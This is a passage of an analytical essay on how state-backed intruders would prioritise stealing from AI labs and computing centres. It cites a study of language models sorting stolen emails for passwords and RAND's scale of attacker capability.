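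This reply is only partly convincing. The Chinese-speaking group also obtained citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, so automated tools can do harm where nobody pays close attention. Sorting stolen material has also become cheap. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million Enron emails. A language model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of its finds were correct. A conventional tool found about half as many, with fewer than 70% correct. Processing the whole collection with a cheap model cost $60 to $100.

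Finding a password is much easier than using a stolen training method, though. A developer that steals a method has to test whether it works on its own models, which takes engineers and computing power it could have spent on its own ideas. AI may make this easier too, but chips will remain limited, particularly in China. A state therefore still has to decide which secrets are worth the effort, even if it can collect far more than it uses.

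Collection priorities will probably affect what intruders do after a break-in more than which labs they break into. Intruders may copy the open-weight company's files automatically and never open them, whereas at the defence lab they would read the files, come back for more and try to stay hidden for years.

Well-defended organisations are a partial exception, because breaking into them is still expensive. The top level of RAND's scale of attackers covers operations that occupy about 1,000 experts for years and cost up to $1 billion. Even China can run only a few of these at a time. If stealing from a computing centre required such an operation, the centre would have to rank near the top of China's collection priorities to become a target.
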